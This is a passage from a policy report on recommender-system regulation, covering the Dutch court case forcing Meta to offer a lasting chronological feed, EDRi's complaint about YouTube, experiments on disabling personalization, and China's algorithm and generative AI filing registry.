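The judge also agreed that a choice must last until the user changes it. Fabbri's legal analysis of the case, *Ineffective by design*, reports that the judge found it implausible that people choose to go back to profiling by moving to another part of an app. Making them choose again each time leads to "choice fatigue", which the judge treated as a dark pattern under Article 25.

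The order gave Meta two weeks to make the choice persistent and put the switch within easy reach on the screens that had failed. For each day of delay, Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000, up to €5 million. The judge refused some other requests, including a "Profiled" label on screens, a pop-up notice about the alternative and fuller disclosure of how the ranking works. *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right to a chronological default* (Golunova, 2025) notes that the order covers only users in the Netherlands.

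### How long the change took

Meta told the court that it could not comply within two weeks, because the order would require radical changes to its platforms that would take at least six to twelve months. It also argued that any order should lapse after the election. Bits of Freedom had claimed in its summons that the work was simple, because X, Bluesky, LinkedIn and the sports app Strava already had lasting settings.

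Fabbri finds Meta's two arguments hard to reconcile. The election was less than four weeks away, so if the court had accepted both, Meta would never have had to change anything. He concludes that Meta did not intend to comply. That goes a little far, because lawyers routinely offer arguments as alternatives, but the result for users would have been as he describes.

Meta then asked the Amsterdam Court of Appeal for time until 31 January 2026. On 28 October, the day before the election, the court gave it until 31 December (Bits of Freedom, 2025). The old switches were therefore still in place when the Dutch voted, although the election was the main reason for the urgency.

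According to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026), Meta said it had made the changes on 6 January 2026. About 4% of users would not see them until mid-March because Meta was still dealing with bugs. If that share was the same on both apps, this would be roughly 400,000 people on Facebook and 330,000 on Instagram.

Most Dutch users got a lasting switch just over three months after the ruling, about half the shortest time Meta had said it needed. The last 4% were due to wait about five and a half months, closer to Meta's estimate. Two weeks was probably unrealistic, as the Court of Appeal acknowledged, but Meta was able to give the other 96% a lasting switch before every bug was fixed.

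Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders* (2026) reports that users got a chronological feed of posts from the accounts they follow, and that this feed stays on once they choose it. The group said Meta seemed to have made most of the required changes and called the compliance partial.

### The appeal and what it left open

Meta appealed, but it withdrew its substantive objections one working day before the January hearing, according to Bits of Freedom (2026). Its remaining objections were mostly procedural. Meta argued that the case was not urgent, particularly once the election was over, and that the original deadline had been too short.

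On 10 March 2026 the Court of Appeal upheld the order. It held that a claim to stop a continuing violation of the DSA is urgent by nature, because users' freedom to gather information is at stake whether or not there is an election. It also doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, though Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the old maximum after 50 days, and the court thought this too weak an incentive for a company of its size.

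The court rejected one of the group's design arguments, that the small downward arrow beside "For You" on Instagram did not make it clear enough that another feed was available. It considered the arrow a common symbol for a menu and found it plausible that users would understand it. In this court's view, therefore, a switch can be easy to reach without words explaining what it does.

**The court never ruled on the missing functions.** Bits of Freedom complained in its summons that users had to return to the profiled feed to open their direct messages or activity overview, and that the interface for the chronological feed lacked essential functions. The first judge found that the group had made no specific demand about the missing functions. It did not add one on appeal, so the Court of Appeal set the argument aside. The order does stop Meta from undoing a user's choice when they move to another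 section, but whether Meta may offer a reduced app to people who refuse profiling remains undecided.

The ruling's authority is limited in other ways too. These were interim proceedings, and the Court of Appeal did not examine whether Meta had broken the DSA because the company had withdrawn its main objections. So in this case only one judge, in a fast procedure, has decided that Article 27(3) requires a lasting choice. *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (Sterling, 2026) reports that Meta plans to challenge the ruling in full proceedings and is "confident in our compliance with the DSA".

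Bits of Freedom announced on 21 May 2026 that Meta had also taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which checks whether the lower courts applied the law correctly and does not reassess the facts. Fabbri thinks a decision for Bits of Freedom could set a significant precedent across the EU, while a decision for Meta might return Dutch users to the version that other Europeans have. But the appeal was mainly about urgency and penalties, so the Supreme Court may never decide what a proper off switch requires.

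### Who should enforce the switch?

Meta also argued that the Commission and regulators at the European level should decide the matter, not courts in individual countries. This argument has some merit. If courts in 27 countries read Article 27(3) differently, Meta might have to build several versions of the same switch, which is hard to reconcile with the DSA's aim of a single market. The Act also makes the Commission the only regulator that can enforce Article 38.

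Fabbri replies that lawsuits help enforce the DSA alongside action by regulators, and he considers Meta's argument legally unsound. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so people can normally rely on it in their national courts. His practical argument seems even stronger, because the Commission had not issued an official interpretation of Article 27(3) and in August 2025 was still inviting bids for research on how users interact with such controls. If Bits of Freedom had left the matter to regulators, Dutch users would probably still have had a switch that reset itself.

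On 5 May 2026, the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened one investigation into Facebook and one into Instagram. EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026) points out that this was more than a year after the April 2025 complaint. According to the regulator's *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026), the investigations will examine whether users can easily reach and change the setting (Article 27(3)) and whether the design manipulates them away from it (Article 25(1)). They do not cover Article 38, which the Commission enforces.

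*Ireland moves deeper into DSA oversight with new Meta dark patterns probe* (Carolan, 2026) estimates that Meta could be fined up to $12 billion per violation, roughly a thousand times the maximum in the Amsterdam case. A finding against Meta could also help users well beyond the Netherlands.

In July 2026, Meta sought a court order to halt these investigations as well, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook parent Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations* (2026). Western People's *Facebook parent firm Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations* adds that a judge gave Meta permission to bring two challenges, and that the court had heard similar cases from X and TikTok's parent company but had not yet decided them. Meta is entitled to contest how a regulator proceeds, but it had earlier told the Dutch courts to leave the matter to regulators.

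### The complaint against YouTube

In March 2026 EDRi filed a complaint about YouTube with the Belgian telecoms regulator. EDRi's *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026) says users can get recommendations without profiling only if they switch off YouTube History, which records what they have watched. Someone who wanted to keep that record, for example to find last week's cooking video again, would have to accept profiling.

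EDRi tested YouTube in February 2026. Turning off profiling took at least five steps on the web and seven in the Android app. Along the way, users saw no mention that a version without profiling existed, but they did see a warning that the change could limit personalized features in other Google products. Turning profiling back on took two clicks from YouTube's home page.

Users who completed all the steps found a home page with no videos, only a permanent prompt to turn the history back on. Recommendations still appeared next to a video while it played, and EDRi presumes that these did not rely on profiling. EDRi takes this as proof that Google could also fill the home page without profiling, for instance with the videos other users watched most in the past day.

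EDRi argues that the blank page breaches Article 38 because the duty applies to each recommender system separately, and Google has removed the home page's recommender instead of offering another version of it. The argument seems sound on the article's wording, but the findings come from a campaigning organisation and the complaint is not a ruling. Article 17 of China's Provisions lets companies turn recommendations off altogether, so under that rule the seven steps would be harder to defend than the blank page.

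### Four tests for an off switch

These cases suggest four tests: whether the switch exists, whether users can find it, whether it lasts, and whether they lose other functions by using it. The table applies these tests to the services with enough evidence. The entries for Zhihu and YouTube, and those in the last column for Meta's apps, are based on the critics' own checks.

| Service | Does it exist? | Can users find it? | Does it last? | Does it cost other functions? | Main source |
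|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhihu, early 2022 | Yes | With difficulty | Not reported | The feed shrank to at most three new items a day | CSIS |
| Facebook, October 2025 | Yes for the home feed and comments; no for Reels | Yes for comments; no for the home feed | No | Allegedly; no ruling | CADE Project |
| Instagram, October 2025 | Yes | Yes on the iPhone and web home screens; no on the Android home screen or in Reels | No | Allegedly; no ruling | CADE Project |
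| Facebook and Instagram in the Netherlands, from January 2026 | Yes, for most users | Largely, after the ordered changes | Yes, for most users | Allegedly; no ruling | Amsterdam Court of Appeal |
| YouTube, February 2026 | Yes beside a playing video; no on the home page | No | Not tested over time; a permanent prompt invites users to switch back | Yes, the viewing history | EDRi |

The law is clearest on the first two tests, which Chinese and EU rules both cover. The requirement that a choice last has weaker support, and in the EU it depends largely on the Dutch interim ruling. In China, the duty to stop recommendations at once would mean little if they could resume the next morning, but Article 17 does not specify how long the choice must last.

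The fourth test has the least support. PIPL's Article 16 forbids companies from refusing someone a service because they withhold or withdraw consent, unless the company needs the data to provide the service. That could help a user who loses the whole service, but it is less clear whether the rule protects a user who gets a poorer version of the same app. In the EU, EDRi relies on the general ban in Article 25 of the DSA on designs that impair free choice, and the Dutch courts did not rule on the question.

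It is also the hardest test to apply, because some losses are unavoidable. A chronological feed cannot pick out a stranger's post that a particular user would enjoy, because that requires a prediction about her. To tell which losses are avoidable, it helps to ask whether the company could provide the same function without profiling anyone. Instagram can let a user open her direct messages, YouTube can keep a list of the videos she has watched, and Zhihu can show her its most popular questions, all without predicting what she will like.

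## Who turns personalization off, and what changes when they do?

There is no public data on how many people in China or the EU have turned personalization off. The best evidence of the effects comes from experiments in which a company turned it off for people, or researchers asked them to go without it for a few weeks. Those people generally clicked, watched or bought less, but it is much harder to say whether they were worse off.

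### The missing numbers

Several large Chinese apps have let users turn personalization off since March 2022, and the first platforms the EU designated as "very large" have had to offer feeds that don't use profiling since August 2023. Neither the companies nor the authorities have published how many people use these options.

The Commission apparently lacked good figures too. Fabbri reports that in August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research into "how often users interact with options to better control their recommendations", including the option to switch to a feed not based on profiling. The contract is worth €250,000, according to *User observations on usage of recommender systems*, a notice from the Commission's digital department, DG CONNECT. The contractor is to survey and observe a panel that reflects the platforms' users in age, gender and computer literacy, but no results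 are public.

The closest thing to an uptake figure comes from the United States, where neither set of rules applies. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues asked active X users which feed they were on (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026), and 24% said the chronological one, which had its own tab. These users were members of a survey panel, so the share may not hold for all X users, let alone TikTok users.

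Polls give much higher numbers. Three weeks before the 2024 European elections, the campaign group People v. Big Tech published a press release titled *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender Systems Turned Off*. The group had commissioned the poll with two other critics of the platforms, according to The Brussels Times' *Fix our feed*. People can tell a pollster they want profiling turned off without making any effort or giving up anything they enjoy, so 61% is a poor guide to how many would use even a good switch.

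### What happened when Alibaba turned it off

The largest experiment took place on an ordinary day in the summer of 2019, before China had either PIPL or the Provisions. Alibaba randomly divided 555,800 customers who opened its app into two groups. For one group, the home page kept using personal data such as age, past clicks and purchases. For the other, it used only data about products and sellers, and so recommended whatever was popular at the time.

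*How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues) reports that customers with a personalized home page clicked on 4.5% of the products they saw on it, while customers without one clicked on 1.1%. Those without one also looked at 33.6% fewer products on the home page and spent 81.1% less through it, according to CKGSB (2024), the business school of lead researcher Sun Tianshu.

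The unpersonalized page was also far more uniform. The number of different products on it fell from 4 million to about 280,000, and the top 1,000 received almost 90% of all views. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, the main paper on the experiment, found that niche merchants suffered disproportionately. By CKGSB's figures, small and medium-sized sellers lost 90% of their home-page sales and leading sellers lost 79%. A 2023 summary with the same title from USC Marshall, Sun's previous school, claims that large merchants were not significantly affected, which is hard to reconcile with a 79% loss. The summary also reports that browsing and purchases fell most among women, newer customers and people from smaller cities and towns.

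These figures cover only the home page. Customers who got the unpersonalized version also searched more, looking at 7% more products in search results and buying 6.4% more through them. Yuan and colleagues calculate that search made up for 22% of the lost views, 7% of the lost clicks and 53% of the lost sales.

Overall sales therefore fell by much less than 81%. Home-page sales fell by 1.106 per customer, in the paper's units, while search sales rose by 0.584. If that rise was the 6.4% increase, search sales had been about 9.1 per customer, compared with 1.363 from the home page. Combined sales would then have fallen from about 10.5 to 10.0, or roughly 5%.

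A 5% fall in sales doesn't show that customers were worse off by that amount. Yuan and colleagues distinguish between customers who arrive already wanting something and those who find something they want while browsing. Clothing and most other categories appeared far less often on the unpersonalized page. When customers saw 90% fewer products in such categories, they searched for 9% more of them, and in categories they had shown an interest in before, their search terms became longer and more specific. These customers seem to have known what they wanted and were worse off because they had to work harder to find it.

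The opposite happened with groceries and furniture. Customers saw four times as many of these products and then searched for 20% more of them, so seeing the products seems to have prompted some of the searches. A lost sale of this second kind may be bad or good for the customer. Someone who opens the app for a phone case and leaves with only a phone case may have missed a lamp she would have loved, or she may have saved the price of a lamp she didn't need. We can't distinguish these cases from the clicks and purchases the researchers recorded.

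The experiment also lasted only one day and gave customers no choice. People who would choose to switch personalization off probably value it less than the average customer, or care more about privacy, which sales figures do not measure. Alibaba might have built a better general home page if it had expected many people to use one for years. Still, the three-quarters drop in the click rate is strong evidence that the products suited people less well. Newer customers may have had more trouble than others finding what they wanted by other means.

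### Going without a personal feed

Researchers at Peking University and elsewhere ran their first experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, in mid-2022. One group logged out of their accounts for about four weeks to stop the personalization, while another stayed off Douyin altogether. The researchers planned for about 75 people in each of these groups and in a control group (Gao 2022, *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage*).

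The abstract of a talk, *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), reports the results without numbers. After the experiment, the people who had gone without personalization used Douyin less than the control group. They also reported working or studying more efficiently and thought worse of the app. Those who had given up Douyin entirely returned to their previous use, and their mental health was, surprisingly, worse. Neither group's cognitive ability or political polarization changed.

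If the first result holds up, a few weeks with a duller feed may change habits more than a few weeks with no feed. But the groups were small, and logging out differs from using Douyin's off switch because people who log out also lose other functions tied to their account.

A larger repeat, with 750 planned participants, began in December 2024 (Gao, 2025, *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)*). Under the analysis plan in *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction* (Gao, Gao and colleagues), people can earn 10 yuan (a little over €1) for each week they stay logged out, and a program checks their online status eight times a day. They also answer a survey question about whether they would be willing to turn off personalized recommendations. The answers could provide a rare Chinese figure on demand for this option, but the trial's registration gives no results.

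A third trial was designed to test whether messages can lead people to turn personalization off. In *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin's Personalized Recommendation Algorithm*, Gao, Lyu and Meng (2025) planned to recruit 1,200 Douyin users and divide them into three equal groups. One group would first read that turning personalization off can help prevent overuse, and a week later that it can broaden their sources of information. The second group would read the same messages in reverse order, and the control group would read unrelated text. The researchers would then track who turned personalization off, whether they later turned it back on, and how long people in the trial spent on Douyin.

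The registration cites a 2024 study by Gao and others for the claim about overuse. This study is probably a write-up of the 2022 experiment, because the larger repeat was still running at the end of 2024.

The trial was due to run from May to July 2025, including a follow-up survey four weeks after the main ones, and its registration gives no results either. Everyone has to upload a screenshot of the page with the off switch, so even the control group, who read nothing about the benefits of turning personalization off, must find it. The share of that group that turns it off could therefore suggest what happens when people only learn where the switch is. The two messages shown to the other participants mention only advantages, so the trial tests persuasion as much as information.

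Two European studies of TikTok do have results. Masciantonio and Gugushvili (2025) ran a two-week experiment with 612 people in the EU, described in *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction*. One group disabled personalization while a control group used TikTok as normal (*Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2025). Turning it off significantly reduced problematic use but had no measurable effect on mental health or on hostility between political camps.

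*For you vs. for everyone* (2025) followed 88 TikTok users through a normal week and then a week with a less personalized feed. In the second week they opened TikTok less often, spent less time on it and had more control over their use, but they also enjoyed it less. There was no separate control group, so the daily surveys about TikTok may have caused some of the change. The loss of enjoyment is still worth taking seriously because the users reported it themselves.

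### Older experiments with chronological feeds

Before these studies, researchers mostly compared personalized feeds with chronological ones and looked for political effects. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. These users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change.

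The 2023 experiment on X suggests why. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned users to X's chronological or algorithmic feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more engaged and shifted towards conservative positions on policy and current events, while those who switched the other way showed no comparable change. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. Turning the algorithm off may therefore leave a user with a chronological feed from accounts that it helped her find.

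### Removing one topic

Many people may want to stop seeing one kind of video without losing the rest of their feed. TikTok offers a "Not Interested" button for this, but users have to press and hold on a video or open the "Share" menu to find it. Kaplan and colleagues tested the button with automated accounts that first watched many videos on one topic. They copied each account's viewing history to several new accounts, so that accounts with the same history could then behave differently.

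In one test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from the share in a feed with no personalization.

The researchers then ran five longer tests on each of three topics. The button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did in three of the five tests for cooking, three for fitness and four for sports betting. After 200 videos, some accounts stopped objecting and watched whatever appeared on the topic, while matching accounts kept objecting. The researchers counted a relapse if, over the next 200 videos, the accounts that had stopped objecting got significantly more of the topic than those that continued.

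| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 tests | 2 of 5 tests |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 tests | 2 of 5 tests |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 tests | 1 of 5 tests |

Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* reports that unwanted topics could return within minutes. Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers, told the outlet that a button that doesn't work as promised is a dark pattern and violates the DSA. TikTok had not replied to the outlet's questions.

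The button worked well while the accounts kept using it, but the topic came back when they watched such videos to the end without objecting. TikTok could reasonably take that as a change of mind about cooking. But for someone trying to stop betting, the button would be most useful if it still worked after they watched a betting video in a weak moment.

The automated accounts each had only one interest, so real users may get different results. Vera and Ghosh (2025) interviewed 14 current and former TikTok users for *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search* and found that attempts to remove unwanted videos had varying success.

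### Why low uptake would not prove that users are content

The share of users who turn personalization off can be much smaller than the share who are unhappy with it. Suppose 300 of a platform's 1,000 users would prefer a decent feed without profiling. If 120 of them know the switch exists, 60 find it, and 20 still use it a month later because the others disliked the feed they got, uptake is 2% even though 30% wanted the option.

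Fewer people reach the switch for personalization when it is hidden. Even the state-owned newspaper China Daily complained about hidden controls in March 2022, in *Regulation on algorithms must have teeth*. Alibaba's results suggest a motive for hiding them, since a shop that stands to lose four fifths of a customer's home-page sales if that customer turns personalization off has little reason to advertise the switch.

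Defaults matter even when a control is easy to find, because many people never think about their settings or put off changing them. The platforms start everyone on the profiled feed, so people who do nothing keep it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, says that platforms should present the options equally and not nudge users towards profiling. Very few users are likely to have been given that kind of choice.

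People may also want to use an app less and still open it out of habit. The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026) describes an American experiment with 1,933 participants, some of whom got a tool for setting daily limits that they usually could not override immediately. The paper reports that the people who got the tool were willing to pay to keep it, so their earlier hours on social media were not good evidence of what they wanted.

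The unpersonalized alternative may also be worse than it needs to be. Someone who turns off YouTube's recommendations and finds the blank home page that EDRi complained about will probably turn them back on, but that is little evidence of whether she would like a good list of popular videos. DSA Observatory doubts that a completely unpersonalized feed is very useful, and criticizes platforms for offering so few other controls. A user who wants a feed based only on topics she picks may stay with the profiled one because it is closer to what she wants than an unpersonalized one.

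Many users probably do prefer personalization, though uptake figures alone cannot show how many. Three quarters of the X users in the 2023 study were on the algorithmic feed even though the other feed had its own tab, and people who tried a less personalized TikTok enjoyed it less.

### What would tell these explanations apart

A platform could show randomly chosen users a screen that describes both feeds neutrally and makes them pick one. If uptake of the unprofiled feed stayed at 2%, contentment with the personalized feed would be the best explanation. If it rose to 25%, hidden controls and defaults would have been holding it down. To test whether the quality of the alternative matters, the platform could give its current unprofiled feed to some of the users who switch and a carefully built one to others, then compare how many in each group stay for a month or more.

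For online shops, researchers would need a months-long experiment that tracks total spending, time spent searching, returned goods and satisfaction. They could also ask customers how much money they would accept to give up personalization. If people bought less but were just as satisfied and returned fewer things, the lost sales would look mostly like a loss for the shop.

Because of a court order, Meta's Dutch users have had a lasting and more accessible switch since early 2026, while Belgian users still have the old design. If the share of people on the chronological feed rose in the Netherlands but not in Belgium, the old design would explain much of the earlier low uptake. Meta should have the data for this comparison but has not published them.

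## What has China's algorithm registry revealed, and to whom?

China's algorithm registry, the CAC's filing system for certain algorithms, has revealed little to users and somewhat more to the regulator. The CAC publishes part of each filing and withholds the rest. The first filings it published, in 2022, described algorithms in large consumer apps. The registry has since expanded to include thousands of generative AI products, which generally need a filing or a simpler registration before they can launch.

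### What a company files

The duty to file covers services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people. The Guangzhou government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes the duty more broadly, as applying to anyone who uses algorithmic recommendation to provide information services in China, though a comment attached to that passage quotes the narrower wording of Article 24. A company unsure whether it must file has good reason to do so, since the form is short and failing to file can lead to a suspension.

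According to the guide, a company first registers itself. Once officials approve its registration, it can file the algorithm. It submits a signed commitment, an account of how it meets its responsibility for algorithm security, a security self-assessment and the text it proposes to publish.

*What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants*, from the newsletter Pekingnology, goes through the CAC's February 2022 user manual for the algorithm registry. Most of the fields are basic. The company enters its number of monthly active users and whether people must register under their real names. It describes the algorithm in up to 200 Chinese characters, about one short paragraph in English, and picks the use from a menu. It also answers yes or no to whether the input includes biometric or identity data. The self-assessment is a separate file of up to 20 megabytes, so any real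 detail is probably there.

Sources disagree on what companies must reveal about training data. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, read the manual as requiring companies to name every open-source and in-house dataset behind the model. Pekingnology found from the same manual that companies could leave this part blank. The manual also mentions sections on the algorithm's "strategy" and on its risks and how the company prevents them, but has no pictures of those pages. Neither reading suggests that companies hand over their code.

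A complete set of documents is enough for a filing number, although the CAC may look more closely in practice.

### Douyin's public filing

The CAC published the first 30 filings in August 2022. They came from 24 companies and all concerned consumer services, according to Linklaters' *China's first batch of algorithm filings revealed*. Most were a single page with six short answers.

One filing in the registry, which Pekingnology translated, explains how Douyin recommends videos. The app collects information about the user's device, location and behaviour, including clicks, searches, downloads and purchases. A deep learning model then estimates how likely the user is to interact with each candidate video. Before showing the results, the software applies "sorting, scattering, intervention, and other mechanisms". The user's response goes back into the model and updates the user's profile.

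"Scattering" presumably means spacing out similar videos. "Intervention" could mean removing illegal videos, promoting the official content that the Provisions favour, or boosting videos that make money. The filing doesn't include enough detail to tell which.

The most informative passage in Douyin's filing is about "information cocoons", in which people see only what they already like. Douyin says it counters them by including some kinds of video that the user seldom watches, plus a random item, each time it makes recommendations. But it doesn't say how much of the feed these take up.

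The rest would fit almost any large video app. Someone who wonders why she keeps getting videos about debt could learn from it that Douyin takes account of what she watches, but not whether finishing a video counts for more than liking one, or whether Douyin has labelled her as short of money.

Weibo's filing for its "hot search" list looks more like a formula. The software adds up search, discussion and dissemination popularity, then multiplies the sum by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du point out that an observer who knew nothing about the algorithm could more or less have guessed this.

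### From recommenders to generative AI

Rules that took effect in January 2023 extended China's filing requirement to "deep synthesis", its term for technology that generates or alters text, images, audio and video. Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* explains that Article 19 of those rules applies the existing filing procedure to such services if they can influence opinion or mobilize people. Companies that supply the underlying technology must also file.

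Synthetic-media filings soon outnumbered those on the early lists of recommenders. A CAC list from April 2023 under the original system had 39 algorithms, according to Digital Policy Alert. The first synthetic-media list, in June 2023, had 41, and the June 2024 list had 492, according to the South China Morning Post's *China approves 487 deepfake algorithms*. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* counted 3,234 synthetic-media records by April 2025. The CAC published its nineteenth list on 30 October 2026, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Published Fifth CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*.

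Separate measures on generative AI followed in August 2023 and led to a second, more demanding procedure. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call the result "dual filing". A chatbot provider must file the algorithm with the central CAC, as a recommender's provider does, and also file the generative service through the CAC's provincial office.

The Guangzhou guide sets out the second procedure:

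1. The company gets a form from the provincial office and carries out its own assessment.
2. It submits a security assessment, its user agreement and privacy policy, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It also provides test accounts, some with its extra content moderation and some without, so officials can see what the model produces when that layer is missing.
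4. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company must revise its documents or adjust what the model can do.
5. The central CAC repeats the review and issues a number if the service passes.

A company whose app only calls a model that someone else has already filed can use a lighter procedure called registration. The local office handles it, and the company does not have to submit a security assessment.

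The table shows how many generative AI products had completed each procedure. The first two rows come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and the last two from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier row in each pair is the later total minus the additions reported for the period in between.

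| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In September and October 2026, registrations rose by 224 and filings by 133, so most of the newcomers were building on models that had already been through the full review.

On 9 November 2026 the CAC replaced its algorithm filing system with a single system for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and blockchain services. Anyone can search it by company, filing name or number, according to ITHome's *网信办：互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线* (2026).

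### Has it informed users?

Users can look up whether an app's algorithm is on file, who filed it and roughly what it does. Generative AI apps must also display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number. This is useful to people who trust one model more than another. But neither the number nor the public description helps users predict what a recommender will show them or change what it does.

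Sheehan and Du compare the filings with model cards, the short documents in which some AI developers describe a model's uses and limitations. Model cards often report how well a model works for different groups of people, so readers can look for bias. The Chinese filings concentrate on security, but the security assessment is not public. In *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, Liu (2025), a graduate student of AI law in Chongqing, also criticizes the registry for lacking a proper disclosure mechanism.

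Researchers have learned much more from the public records than ordinary users are likely to. Trivium China combined the records into a spreadsheet listing each tool's owner, province, approval date and purpose. From this, it estimated that about 2,000 companies were offering generative AI to the Chinese public and that state-linked entities had registered about 22% of the tools. The United States has no comparable list. Although China's records are useful for studying the industry, they provide little information about how any particular product treats its users.

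### Has it informed the regulator?

Sheehan and Du make the best case that the registry has revealed something useful to Chinese officials. They argue that before the registry, officials "didn't know what they didn't know", and that the filings gave them a basic picture of which influential algorithms existed and where to ask for more information. They compare this to China's early attempts to control the internet, which outsiders often called futile. The government slowly learned how the industry worked and then tightened its control.

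From a 200-character description and a self-assessment, officials can learn what a company thinks of its algorithm, which may be useful, but they could not run or inspect the algorithm. The manual therefore does not support an early claim in Interconnected's *So which algorithms do the Chinese regulators have*, which called the first list "monumental" because a major regulator had apparently gained access to the algorithms behind commercial products.

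Pekingnology takes the opposing view, that the registry is mostly paperwork, under the subtitle "Not as sexy as the headlines sound". Liu adds that it is unclear what a filing must contain and that lawyers disagree about its legal nature. He proposes treating a filing as an "administrative fact", which roughly means that officials record information without granting permission.

The CAC may also struggle to use the information it receives. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting where ByteDance's staff had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials. This was only one meeting, and the CAC may have hired more specialists since.

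Most updates are also invisible in the registry, according to Qian's analysis in *China's AI Landscape* of more than 6,000 generative AI records up to November 2025. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, for example, appear under a single "DeepSeek" entry. Recommenders probably have the same problem, because a description as general as Douyin's would remain accurate even if the company changed every ranking weight.

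The number of filings is a poor measure of what the CAC has learned, partly because local governments pay for them. Qian reports that dozens of cities offer between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (about €60,000 to €600,000) per filing. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Some companies may therefore have filed mainly for the money.

Other critics worry more about political control than paperwork. TechNode's *Regulators prioritize public opinion control as China's new algorithm rules take effect* (2022) reported that the day before the Provisions took effect, the CAC stressed its focus on companies that can influence public opinion. The filing threshold supports this reading, since it depends on influence over opinion, not harm to users. As written, it requires a small news app to file, while a travel site that overcharges loyal customers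 might not have to. In practice, the registry does include shops and delivery platforms, and some filings describe measures to protect couriers.

Sheehan and Du also hold a version of this view, noting that the government alone decides what counts as security or risk, and that the system does not invite citizens to judge whether an algorithm is biased. This is compatible with their argument about knowledge, because a list of influential algorithms is as useful to a censor as to an official who protects consumers. There is good evidence that the registry created such a list, but much less that officials understand the recommenders on it or have used the list to improve them.

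### Does it control who can launch?

The provider of a recommendation algorithm can file after launch, so the app may already have millions of users when the CAC receives the documents. The fine for not filing is small, but the South China Morning Post reports that domestic app stores could remove a synthetic-media product whose algorithm is not registered.

For generative AI, the review comes before launch and so works much like a licence, whatever its legal classification. Qian estimates that it usually takes two to five months for a newly developed model and two to three months for a product that uses an existing one. The Beijing Cyberspace Administration's *北京市生成式人工智能服务已登记信息公告（2026年11月19日）* (2026) presents even the lighter registration procedure as the step that allows an application to go online.

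Apple's experience suggests how much filing can matter. Apple first released Apple Intelligence, its AI features for phones and computers, to American users in October 2024. The CAC announced the Chinese filing on 15 July 2026, along with filings for phone assistants from Huawei, Vivo, Xiaomi and Nubia, according to JRJ's *网信办发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). Other obstacles, such as finding a Chinese partner, may explain part of the delay.

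The registry's clearest effect is to control entry, since a model that fails the tests cannot launch until the company changes something. The blocked keywords and the test accounts suggest that officials look mainly at what a model will and won't write. The Guangzhou guide gives little sign that they test how a service personalizes its answers, although they do receive its privacy policy.

**No publicly known enforcement action has relied on the contents of a filing.** Such a case might arise if an inspector found that an app analyses faces after the company had answered "no" to the question about biometric data. Officials may have checked filings against apps in private.

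The known cases concern other matters or missing filings. One of ten cases the CAC published in September 2025 concerned a Zhejiang technology company and the duty to assess the safety of synthetic media, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases*. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that had broken rules, Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports. That total does not show how many had failed to file. But the CAC's plan for a similar campaign in 2025 listed unfiled generative AI services among its targets, so regulators do use the absence of a filing against companies.

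### The EU's archives and database

The EU has no register of recommender systems. The Commission can ask very large platforms about their algorithms, but the platforms do not have to file a description of each recommender with a public authority. Anyone comparing the recommenders of ten platforms would have to read ten sets of terms and conditions.

The DSA's advertising archives are one of the two nearest equivalents. Article 39 requires very large platforms to keep a public, searchable archive of the advertisements they show, and to keep each one there for a year after it last appears. Each entry must include the advertisement, who paid for it, when it ran, how many people it reached, and which groups the advertiser targeted or excluded.

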